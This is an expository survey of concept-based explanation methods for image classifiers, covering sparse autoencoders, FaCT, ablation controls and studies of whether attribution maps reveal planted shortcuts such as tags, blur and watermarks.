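*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to networks that draw boxes around objects or outline them pixel by pixel. An ordinary attribution map is often uninformative for these networks because it looks much like the outline they have already drawn. In a photograph of a horse jumping a hurdle, the concept maps showed that part of the evidence for the horse came from a concept for vertical bars, located on the hurdle. The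 network could have outlined the horse correctly while relying partly on the hurdle.

Ranking concepts by activation alone would have been misleading here, because strong activations in the same image could belong to the rider or to something that had no effect on the outline. Dreyer and colleagues therefore use relevance. They also compare the concept maps with known outlines or boxes, and give each concept a context score that measures how much it represents the background rather than the object. An auditor could sort concepts by this score and inspect those at the top, without having to notice a faint patch on a map. The method treats each channel as a concept, but Dreyer and colleagues note that it could instead use directions that combine channels.

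CRAFT's maps trace how a concept's activation depends on the image, so they show which pixels caused the network to detect the concept but not how much the concept then affected the class score. The map of the white light in the railway example would look the same if the concept's weight were 2.5 instead of −1.0. An auditor should therefore print the contribution beside each map, particularly if the maps have separate colour scales.

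### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is another way to learn a dictionary. For an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ holds the concept activations, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. Training penalises reconstruction error and total activation, and the second penalty pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest entries. The concept contributions at the penultimate layer follow from the same weighted sum as before.

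Unlike matrix factorisation, a trained autoencoder needs only one pass to analyse a new image. It can easily handle thousands of concepts shared by all classes, and it accepts negative activations, which are common in vision transformers. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* used 8,192 concepts to describe a layer with 768 channels. The reconstruction captured 99.8% of the variance in the test activations.

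Despite this accuracy, the concepts were not easy to name. One concept mainly associated with rear landing gear also responded to engines, and the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly all showed Boeing 737s. Labeling it "landing gear" would hide the possibility that it detects one type of aircraft. A large dictionary can also spread a single pattern over many entries, so an auditor may have to group related concepts before any of them looks important.

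### Networks whose concepts add up by design

A dictionary learned after training describes a network that works without it, so splitting the class score into the dictionary's concepts always leaves a remainder. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by making the dictionary part of the classifier. It inserts a sparse autoencoder into the network and passes only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the later layers, so whatever the dictionary leaves out can't affect the class score.

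The other layers are of a special type called B-cos, which have no constant terms. A B-cos layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on the input itself, so for any given image the whole chain of layers amounts to one set of weights. This allows an exact split of the class score at any layer, not just the last:

$$S_c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} \tilde{W}_{i,j,k}(U)\, U_{i,j,k}$$

Here $U_{i,j,k}$ is the activation of concept $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $\tilde{W}(U)$ contains the weights for this image. A concept's contribution is the sum of its terms over all positions. The same property allows each concept's activation to be split exactly among the pixels.

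The dictionaries contain 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks. In one photograph of a school bus, an early concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the class score. The network classified a basketball photograph as "volleyball", and an ordinary map did not show why. The concept contributions showed that balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs supported both classes. This comparison needs a shared dictionary because it uses the same concepts for both scores.

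Even when concept contributions add up to the class score, a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it, because removal also changes the effective weights on the remaining concepts. For example, a standard B-cos unit with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 outputs the weighted sum of its two inputs multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the inputs and the weights. With inputs of 3 and 4, the cosine is 1, the output is 5 and the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. If the second input becomes zero, the cosine falls to 0.6 and the output to 1.08. The output drops by 3.92, although the second input contributed only 3.2.

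Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that their contributions ranked concepts better than Sobol indices or gradients. Removing concepts in order of contribution lowered the class score and overall accuracy faster than using the other two rankings, especially in earlier layers. They also found a small set of concepts that contributed to every decision. These concepts could fill the top of an auditor's list without distinguishing one class from another.

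The separate maps also helped people understand the concepts. In a study with 38 volunteers, ratings of how easy a concept was to interpret tended to rise when the example images came with maps, by about half a point out of five for early layers. One of the largest increases was three points, for a background concept. People may find it hard to recognise a background concept from example photographs alone because they look for what the objects have in common.

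FaCT is most useful to someone who can choose or retrain the classifier, because its concept contributions describe the new network. An existing classifier might use different evidence even if it were equally accurate.

### Measuring whether the explanation matches the scores

Kumar and Ahuja tested how well concept explanations reproduce what a network computes. Their measure uses only what an explanation provides, which is the activation of each concept and its importance for each class. It multiplies the two, adds up the results for every class, and compares these totals with the network's real outputs:

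$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, z_{i,k}$$

Here $z_{i,k}$ is the activation of the $k$th concept for class $i$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. The distance between the two sets of scores is half the sum of their absolute differences after both are converted to probabilities. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

The measure was tested on explanations of known quality, using a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. An explanation made from the network's own final weights had a perfect error score of 0. The error rose to 0.862 with random importances and to 0.883 when the concepts were random too. Two older measures failed this test. One gave a perfect score even with random importances, because it never used them. The other trained an extra network to turn concepts into activations, and it reproduced the classifier's top answer 98%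 of the time with random concepts but only 9% of the time with the perfect explanation.

They then compared seven methods, giving each five concepts per class:

| Method | Error in probabilities | Agreement with the network's top answer |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| C-SHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
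| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

CRAFT's explanations usually pointed to the right class, but their error in probabilities was almost as high as that of random explanations. Even the sparse autoencoder misplaced about a fifth of the total probability. Using more concepts improved CRAFT little or not at all.

This doesn't contradict the proof that contributions give the best ranking at the penultimate layer. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance, not weights. If the measure multiplied the activations in the railway example by these indices, the score would be about 1.9 instead of 7.5, even with the correct dictionary and ranking. Part of CRAFT's poor result could therefore come from a difference in units. Using the exact weights instead would remove that part.

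Kumar and Ahuja emphasise another cause, which better weights would not remove. Most of the methods learn each class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts reproduce images of other classes badly. The measure includes errors for all 101 classes, so these errors weigh heavily in the result. An auditor who wants to know why one image scored highly for its predicted class may be less affected, but the problem is more serious for someone comparing classes. MCD and HU-MCD also use separate concepts for each class but did better because each concept covers several directions instead of one.

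The measure applies only to the final layer, and it doesn't assess whether people can understand the concepts. A list of the network's own weights would get a perfect score but explain very little.

### What a sparse autoencoder may miss

Sparse autoencoders did best in that comparison, but they can only find concepts that fit certain assumptions. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out these assumptions for several common types of sparse autoencoder.

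In the standard type of autoencoder, a concept becomes active when a weighted sum passes a threshold, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose that, along the same direction, a lamp produces an activation of 5 and its faint reflection produces 1. A concept that responds to both is on in either case, so being on doesn't distinguish them. A concept that responds at 1 but not at 5 would also respond at 0, when neither is present. The autoencoder therefore can't have a separate concept for the reflection, even if the network processes it differently from the lamp.

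Hindupur and colleagues tested this with artificial clusters of points in two dimensions. They scored how well the best concepts matched each cluster, with 1 for a perfect match. The standard type scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 for one that a line could not. SpaDE, a new type that measures the distance to typical examples, scored 1 for both.

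TopK autoencoders have a different limitation. They use the same number of active concepts, $k$, for every input, even though some patterns need many more directions to describe than others. In a test with patterns of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK captured at least 80% of a pattern's variance only when $k$ was larger than the pattern's number of dimensions. A small $k$ could therefore preserve a simple colour concept but lose much of a more complicated one.

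The team also tested activations from DINOv2, a large vision transformer, on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's best concepts matched the classes most closely, with a perfect match for a few. But SpaDE can also split one pattern into several overly specific concepts, which would lower each one's ranking. The tests mostly treated concepts as mutually exclusive, whereas secondary concepts typically appear together with the main one. The experiments show that the choice of autoencoder can hide a concept, but they don't measure how often it hides a secondary concept in an ordinary classifier.

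FaCT computes its answer from the dictionary's concepts, so a pattern that the autoencoder misses can't influence that answer. The loss may reduce accuracy, but it doesn't make the explanation incomplete. In an ordinary network, the missed pattern still affects the class score. Its effect may appear in the remainder, which an auditor can measure, or be mixed into the contributions of other concepts. An important pattern may therefore lack its own entry even when the remainder is small and the contributions add up to nearly the full score.

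## Testing whether a secondary concept changes the decision

A large concept contribution may not affect the classifier's answer, because the concept may support a rival class just as much. Suppose a classifier gives a railway signal a score of 10.0 for red and 8.5 for orange, and a concept for the image border contributes 3.0 to red (the figures are invented). Whether the border decides the answer depends on what it contributes to orange:

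| | Red | Orange | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 10.0 | 8.5 | red |
| Border removed, if it gave orange 3.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | red |
| Border removed, if it gave orange 0.5 | 7.0 | 8.0 | orange |

The border supplies 30% of red's score in both cases. In the first, it supports both classes equally and the margin stays at 1.5. In the second, it adds 2.5 to a margin of only 1.5, so removing it changes the answer. If concept $j$ contributes $c_j^a$ to the predicted class $a$ and $c_j^b$ to a rival $b$, removing it changes the margin from $M_{ab}$ to

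$$M'_{ab} = M_{ab} - (c_j^a - c_j^b)$$

The rival wins if the result is negative. An auditor has to check every rival, not just the runner-up. For example, if violet scored 6.0 and the border was lowering its score by 2.0, removing the border would raise violet to 8.0, above both red and orange in the first case.

The formula is exact at the penultimate layer. At earlier layers, the auditor has to remove the concept and run the rest of the network.

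### Removing one concept

To test a concept found by a sparse autoencoder, researchers usually set its activation to zero, rebuild the layer's activations from the other concepts and compute the class scores again. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* describes this test for each of its eight concepts, using the 50 image patches that activated the concept most strongly. Because rebuilding the activations introduces some error, the study measured the effect of each removal against activations rebuilt from all the concepts, and found that no removal changed a prediction.

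Results for individual concepts show why the margin matters. Removing a concept for airliner windows lowered the correct class's score by 0.074 but the margin by only 0.016, probably because the windows also counted as evidence for other airliners. Removing a concept for the struts between a biplane's wings lowered the score by 0.121 and the margin by 0.186, so the removal must also have raised the strongest rival's score.

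The removals changed the probability of the correct class by at most 0.003, which suggests that the classifier was very confident about these photographs. A concept that doesn't change the decision on them could still change it on images where the top two classes have similar probabilities, so an auditor should include such images.

### Removing several concepts together

Removing concepts one at a time can miss those that change the decision only when removed together. Suppose red leads orange by 1.5, and the border and the signal's housing each contribute 1.0 to that lead. Removing either one leaves red ahead, but removing both puts orange ahead by 0.5. In earlier layers, redundancy can hide a concept's effect on the score as well as on the decision, for example when either a lamp's colour or its position is enough for the network.

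A dictionary of 8,192 concepts has more than 33 million pairs, so testing every combination is impractical. At the penultimate layer, however, an auditor can rank the concepts by their contribution to the margin over a particular rival and remove them, largest first, until the margin becomes negative. The removed concepts are the smallest group whose removal lets that rival win. To test for hidden evidence, the auditor could also keep all the concepts for the lamp and remove everything else at once.

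The combined effect of several removals can be much larger than the sum of their individual effects. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, removed whole blocks of layers from an image classifier by replacing each block's output with its average over 256 images. In the smallest model, removing the six attention blocks one at a time lowered ImageNet accuracy by between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points each, and these drops add up to about 3 points. Removing all six together lowered it by 20.6 points. Blocks are much larger than concepts, so the ratio may not be the same for concepts.

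### Concept deletion and insertion curves

The deletion and insertion tests for attribution maps also work with concepts in place of pixels, and each produces a curve of the class score. The red signal from the previous section, with a lamp, a dark housing and a white light as its concepts, gives this deletion curve:

| Concepts removed | Red | Yellow | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
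| Lamp | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Lamp and housing | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| All three | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Red's score drops by 3.0 when the housing goes, but the margin doesn't change, because the housing supports yellow equally.

Fel and colleagues used such curves to compare Sobol indices with TCAV, and the Sobol indices did better. They later compared eight importance measures on a ResNet-50, averaging the curves over ten ImageNet classes. They also removed concepts at random and checked how well the change in output correlated with the importance assigned to those concepts.

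These results are good evidence that some rankings match the network better than others. They are weaker evidence about whether secondary concepts change decisions, because the curves show the score of one class averaged over many images. An auditor could use the same procedure but plot the margin and the share of images whose predicted class changes.

### Keeping only the top concepts

Researchers can also keep only the strongest concepts, rather than remove a secondary one, and check whether the prediction stays the same. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *VisionLogic* with the individual units of the penultimate layer, which they call features. For each image, they ranked the features by their contribution to the predicted class. They started with only the constant terms of the 1,000 class scores, then added each feature's contributions to all the scores in ranked order until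 the originally predicted class had the highest score.

They ran this on the ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images, leaving out 34 for one model:

| Model | Features in the layer | Median number needed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 1 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 768 | 3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1,024 | 4 |
| Swin-T (vision transformer) | 768 | 7 |

For at least half the images, ResNet-50's top feature was enough alone, while Swin-T needed seven or more features. Each model's median was the same on more than a million training images. These results suggest that secondary features are more often necessary in the newer architectures, at least for ranking the predicted class first.

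A short list doesn't mean that the remaining features are unimportant, because the procedure stops at the first lead, however small. Suppose the scores of 10.0 for red and 8.5 for orange break down like this:

| Concept | Red | Orange |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Border | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The lamp alone puts red ahead by 4.0 to 3.5, so the procedure would stop after one concept. Yet removing the border from the full image changes the answer to orange. Removing a concept can therefore change the decision even when a stronger concept is enough to produce that decision on its own.

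The count can also be too high, since a feature that raises several classes equally may rank near the top without helping to separate them. Even a list with one feature may still cover several concepts. Geng and colleagues found that one feature of the ResNet-50 responded to both fox ears and the tops of churches.

### Removing and keeping concepts in CLIP

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. They trained PatchSAE, a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 concepts, on the activations of a late layer. For each ImageNet class, they selected the concepts that were active most often in its training images. They then measured CLIP's accuracy after removing these concepts or keeping only them, and varied how many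 they selected.

CLIP's original accuracy was 68.25%. Rebuilding its activations from all the concepts lowered this to 64.82%, and removing every concept lowered it to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. Lim and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they removed the concepts most typical of each class, and rose as they kept more of them. Removing the same number of random concepts, or of the concepts most frequent across the whole dataset, had little effect until the number was large. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) similarly reports a sharp drop for another version of CLIP after researchers set the most active concepts to zero.

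The dataset-wide control is more informative than the random one. Its concepts are active in many images but may support many classes about equally, like the border in the first case above. The random control is much weaker because, on average, only about 149 of the 49,152 concepts were active in any one patch, so removing 100 at random would take away less than one active concept per patch. A fairer control would choose at random among concepts that were active to a similar degree. The random concepts in the aircraft study, which had almost no effect, may have had the same problem.

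The experiment shows that groups of class-specific concepts matter to CLIP's decisions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the second or third concept. It also selects concepts by frequency, which can be a poor measure of their influence. In one class, Geng and colleagues found a vision-transformer feature that was active in 78.1% of images but among the features needed for the prediction in only 10.0%. The choice of which concepts to keep also appears to depend on each image's true class. If so, keeping only the concepts typical of that class partly reveals the correct answer.

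### Changing the feature in the image

The tests so far alter the network's activations. To connect a concept to something visible, researchers also have to edit the image and check that the concept's activation and the decision both change.

In the aircraft study, blurring the single patch where a concept was most active changed 1.5% of predictions, compared with 0.5% for a random patch. Blurring the surrounding 3 × 3 patches as well changed 22.0%, compared with 4.5% for a random region of the same kind. This larger blur also lowered the margin by 4.9, more than 40 times as much as removing the concept from the whole image did.

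These two results measure different things. Blurring a region weakens every concept there, so it overstates the effect of any single one. Removing one concept from the activations can understate the effect of a visual pattern if the dictionary has split that pattern across several entries. The study shows that the regions matter, but not how much of the effect comes from the pattern each concept is named after.

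Geng and colleagues tested the link between image and feature more directly by blurring larger and larger regions, guided by an attribution map for the feature, until the feature's activation fell below a threshold. This worked for 99.3% of the tested features in the vision transformer and 89.9% in the ResNet-50. However, blurring random rectangles of about the same area also worked for 81.4% of the ResNet-50's features, and the successful guided regions typically covered almost half the image. A successful region is therefore only weak evidence of what a ResNet feature responds to. The test also doesn't require the predicted class to change.

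In a stronger test, an auditor predicts the result before running it. In the railway example where the border adds 2.5 to red's margin over orange, the auditor could crop the same photograph differently. If this halves the border concept's activation and leaves the other concepts alone, the margin should fall by about 1.25, from 1.5 to 0.25. If the concept's activation falls but the margin stays the same, the contribution was misleading. If the margin falls by much more than that, the new crop probably changed something else too.

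### Unnatural activations

Setting an activation to zero can create a state the network never encounters, and the damage may come from that state instead of the missing information. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, demonstrated this with register tokens, which are extra slots that some vision transformers use for information not tied to a particular patch. A classifier built on DINOv3's output stayed at about 62% accuracy when they replaced the registers' contents with averages, with random noise of a similar size, or with the contents of the same registers from other images. Setting the registers to zero reduced its accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%, which would have made the registers look indispensable without the other tests.

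The network therefore depended on having plausible values in the registers, but not on the specific information from that image. The replacement test could also detect information that did matter. Putting an average in the token that summarises the image reduced accuracy to 0.1%, as zeros did.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, describes three main alternatives to setting an activation to zero. Mean ablation uses the average activation over a reference set, resample ablation uses the activation from another input, and optimal ablation uses the constant that least harms the model's performance. If replacing a concept's value changes the decision only when the replacement is zero, an auditor should suspect that the zero itself caused the change. Zero may be less of a problem for sparse autoencoder concepts, which are inactive in most images, than for a concept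 present in every image of a class.

Replacing a concept's contribution with its average can hide a real effect, because this tests only how much the image differs from the average. If the border contributes 3.0 to the score for red in one image and 2.8 on average, the replacement lowers the score by only 0.2, even though the network relies on the border in every image. Setting the contribution to zero tests the effect of removing the concept entirely. It is useful to report both results and to say which images were used to compute the average.

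### Controls of equal size

Any large enough change to a network's activations can disrupt it, so a concept's effect needs to be compared with the effect of an equally large change. Kousar and Zia built this control for their blocks. If removing a block changes the activations by $\Delta$, the control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order, $\Pi\Delta$. This change has the same size and enters at the same place, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The damage from removing the block minus the damage from the shuffled change is the part that depends on what the block computed.

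In the smallest model, removing the attention block that looked most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, while a control that applied shuffled changes instead lowered it by 1.29. The block's high rank therefore reflected its sensitive position in the network, not its own contribution. The same comparison supported the result for all six attention blocks together. Removing them lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, while shuffled changes lowered it by 7.8, even when neighbouring blocks shared the same shuffle so that their changes still reinforced each other.

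Removing concept $j$ subtracts $u_j v_j$ from the activations, where $u_j$ is the concept's activation and $v_j$ is its direction. As a control, an auditor can subtract a vector of the same length in a random direction. If removing the border concept lowers the margin by 2.5 and none of 100 random changes lowers it by more than 0.4, the size of the change can't explain the result.

The control needs more than one random draw. For one block in another network, a single shuffle gave an estimate of 1.65 points for the contribution of the block's content, but the average over ten shuffles was only 0.32. The control can also be unnatural in its own way. In the first layer of a third network, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real removal a drop of only 1.4, possibly because shuffling put large values into channels that are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second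 control, which flips signs at random and keeps every value in its original channel.

### Correlated concepts

Removing one concept can damage another if the two tend to appear together. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) explains that a classifier trained to detect an irrelevant concept will also use features of the main task when the two are correlated in the data, so the direction it learns contains information about both.

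For example, suppose the directions for a lamp and a border are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and an image contains 2 units of lamp and 1 unit of border. Its activations are $(2.6, 0.8)$. Some methods remove the whole component along the border's direction, which is 2.2 units because it includes part of the lamp. This leaves $(1.28, -0.96)$, which reduces the evidence along the lamp's direction from 2 to 1.28. The score for red could fall sharply because of this lost lamp evidence, and an auditor might attribute the drop to the border.

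Subtracting only the 1 unit that the dictionary assigns to the border would leave the lamp intact only if the dictionary has separated the two correctly. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, argue that the features of ordinary sparse autoencoders are often too ambiguous for this kind of test. They instead train some of the concepts on labels that specify whether and where a known pattern appears. This makes the removal easier to interpret, but someone has to think of the pattern beforehand.

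A drop in accuracy on images without the concept is one sign of the problem. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports accuracy separately for images with and without a misleading pattern. One existing method of muting a concept narrowed the gap between the two groups, but reduced accuracy on the clean images to levels the paper treats as unacceptable. An auditor should therefore test every removal on images that lack the concept, where it ought to change almost nothing, and check whether the activations of related concepts stay the same.

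### Harm to rare groups

Overall accuracy can hide that a concept is decisive for a small group of images. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 100 of which show signals in heavy glare. If removing a concept cuts accuracy on those 100 from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. If the removal also corrects 50 errors elsewhere, overall accuracy doesn't change.

Classes can differ in the same way. In *SALVE* (2025), researchers gradually suppressed one class's dominant concept and tracked each class's accuracy. Some classes were more sensitive than others. These differences remained across ten autoencoders trained from different random starting points, which suggests that they came mainly from the network and not from the dictionary that a particular autoencoder learned.

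Average confidence can be misleading too. When Kousar and Zia disabled one mechanism throughout their smallest model, its average confidence rose from 0.61 to 0.73 while accuracy fell by 1.1 points. For each removal, an auditor should count the predictions that change in each direction, and report these counts and the margins by class and any condition that might matter, such as weather, camera or panel type. If a group has only a few images, the auditor needs more to conclude much from finding no changes. If none of 20 images changes its predicted class, the true rate of change could still be above 10%.

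## How well explanations reveal planted shortcuts

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows all the shortcuts a classifier uses, so it's impossible to tell whether an explanation has missed one. To test explanations, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the network has learned it, and check whether an explanation reveals it.

### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people detect a shortcut when they don't know what to look for. The three tasks were sorting hand X-rays into five stages of development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, they altered the training images of one class by adding a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they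 added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class the shortcut had marked in training. They treated the network as a shortcut network if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every shortcut.

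The team drew maps with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. They compared maps using an index of visual similarity, on which 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The ideal map for a shortcut network marks only the shortcut. These ranges cover all four methods and all three tasks:

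| Maps compared | Meaning of a high value | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map and the ideal map | The map reveals the shortcut | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, images without the shortcut | The map gives no warning | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, images with the shortcut | The normal network raises a false alarm | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

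The maps usually marked the tag when it was in the image, but they mostly failed to mark the blur, even though it covered a specific area, the background. The size of that failure is uncertain because, for the hand X-rays, an appendix table gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison with blur, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

False alarms were a serious problem even for the tag. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those of the shortcut networks (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a network relied on it when it did not.

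Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, for images without the shortcut, the maps give no sign that anything is wrong. The similarity scores are less clear, because with three of the four methods the two networks' maps were only weakly similar (0.32–0.42 for the tag). But an auditor usually has no normal network for comparison, and the maps of two normal networks trained from different starting points might differ just as much.

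### Concepts and training images

The team ran similar tests on two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were six regions that a radiologist would examine. When the researchers added the tag or the stripes to this list, TCAV revealed that the network relied on them. It did poorly at detecting the blur, even when the blur was on the list. When they left the shortcut off the list, the scores for the six regions showed no detectable sign of it. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the attribution maps.

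Finding concepts automatically could remove the need to guess, but only if it isolates the shortcut. The team tested the segmentation step of ACE, an older concept method that cuts images into segments and groups similar ones. This step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur. CRAFT uses rectangular crops instead of segments, so it could do better or worse.

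The third kind of explanation ranks the training images by how much removing each one would change the network's error on a test image. When the test image contained the shortcut, more of the top-ranked training images for a shortcut network contained it too. This held for all three shortcuts, including blur. However, the auditor has to choose a test image with the shortcut and then notice what the training images have in common. More of the top-ranked images also came from the test image's class, which people normally take as a sign that a network is working well.

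A ranked training image doesn't show which part of it mattered. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, address this by drawing a map on the training image. They first compute how similarly the training image and the test image would change the network's weights $\theta$:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z^{\text{train}}),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z^{\text{test}})\big)$$

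Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network's loss, and $z$ is an image together with its label. The map shows how much a slight change to each pixel of the training image would change $S$. Bacha and George report that these maps revealed small planted patches that conventional attribution methods missed. But because the last step is a gradient map, the result may also highlight things that are merely conspicuous.

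Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some learned about possible shortcuts beforehand and others did not. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median answers for shortcut networks were:

| Explanation | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
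|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and had TCAV rejected the shortcut networks. SmoothGrad users were neutral about these networks, whether or not they knew about possible shortcuts. They gave normal networks a median rating of 4, so the maps may have raised some doubt about the shortcut networks, but not enough for users to reject them.

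### Information that people do not notice

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain information about a shortcut even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier, which took one explanation at a time and predicted whether it came from a shortcut network or a clean one.

For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes. The shortcut was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. Explanations from 70 networks of each kind trained the second classifier, and the other 30 of each kind tested it on new images. Its accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, measures how much the explanations reveal:

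| Images and shortcut | Integrated Gradients maps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3D shapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

On the 3D shapes, the maps revealed the shortcut at least 98% of the time, even for images that lacked the shortcut and belonged to a class it had never marked. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in these maps that a person could have used to detect the shortcut.

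They also criticised the similarity scores in the earlier study. When they replaced attribution maps with pure noise, the similarity to the ideal map was still 0.965, while their own classifier fell to 51%. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two random images score almost zero on the same index, so the index probably depends on details such as how the maps are scaled. This makes the scores' absolute values hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the result with the 200 participants.

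The main findings of the two studies are compatible. People failed to find an unfamiliar shortcut from the explanations, while a trained classifier succeeded. But the classifier had a large advantage because it learned from 140 labelled networks, half of them trained with the same shortcut it later had to detect. An auditor who has one network and doesn't know what is wrong with it has no such examples. The experiment also doesn't show that a classifier trained on the square would recognise reliance on a stripe.

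The classifier may have detected something other than the shortcut. The shortcut networks were trained on altered images and the clean networks on unaltered ones, and this difference could change a network's maps in many ways. A stricter comparison would use networks trained on images with the same mark, but where the mark did not predict the label.

### Watermarks that predict nothing

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 cat photographs from 4,800 dog photographs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so the networks could use it as a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each class, so it did not help predict the class. In the third, none of the training photographs had the watermark.

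They measured performance by how often a network gives a random dog photograph a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark as shortcut | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

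The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the networks in the top row used the watermark. The networks trained with an uninformative watermark barely used it. If attribution maps show what a network relies on, the watermark should be much brighter in the first group's maps.

The watermark was only slightly brighter in the attribution maps when it had been a shortcut in training than when it had been uninformative. The team tested five methods: Integrated Gradients, the related Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution, which projects activations back onto the image. For each map, they divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whatever the network had learned. The watermark's presence explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio. Its role in training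 explained only 2–3%, although the ratio was consistently higher when the watermark had been a shortcut.

The watermark was brightest in the maps of networks trained without it. This may be correct, because the watermark disrupted those networks, as the drop from 0.90 to 0.85 shows, and a faithful map should mark it. The other two groups provide stronger evidence against the maps, because the watermark affected their performance very differently but their maps looked almost the same. However, the team took absolute values before measuring the maps, so the signs of the attributions might still have distinguished the two groups.

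Clark and colleagues argue that the methods respond mainly to conspicuous structure in the image. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network. When the team reversed the brightness encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area less attribution than before, even though the pictures were the same and the retrained networks performed about equally well. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave that area more.

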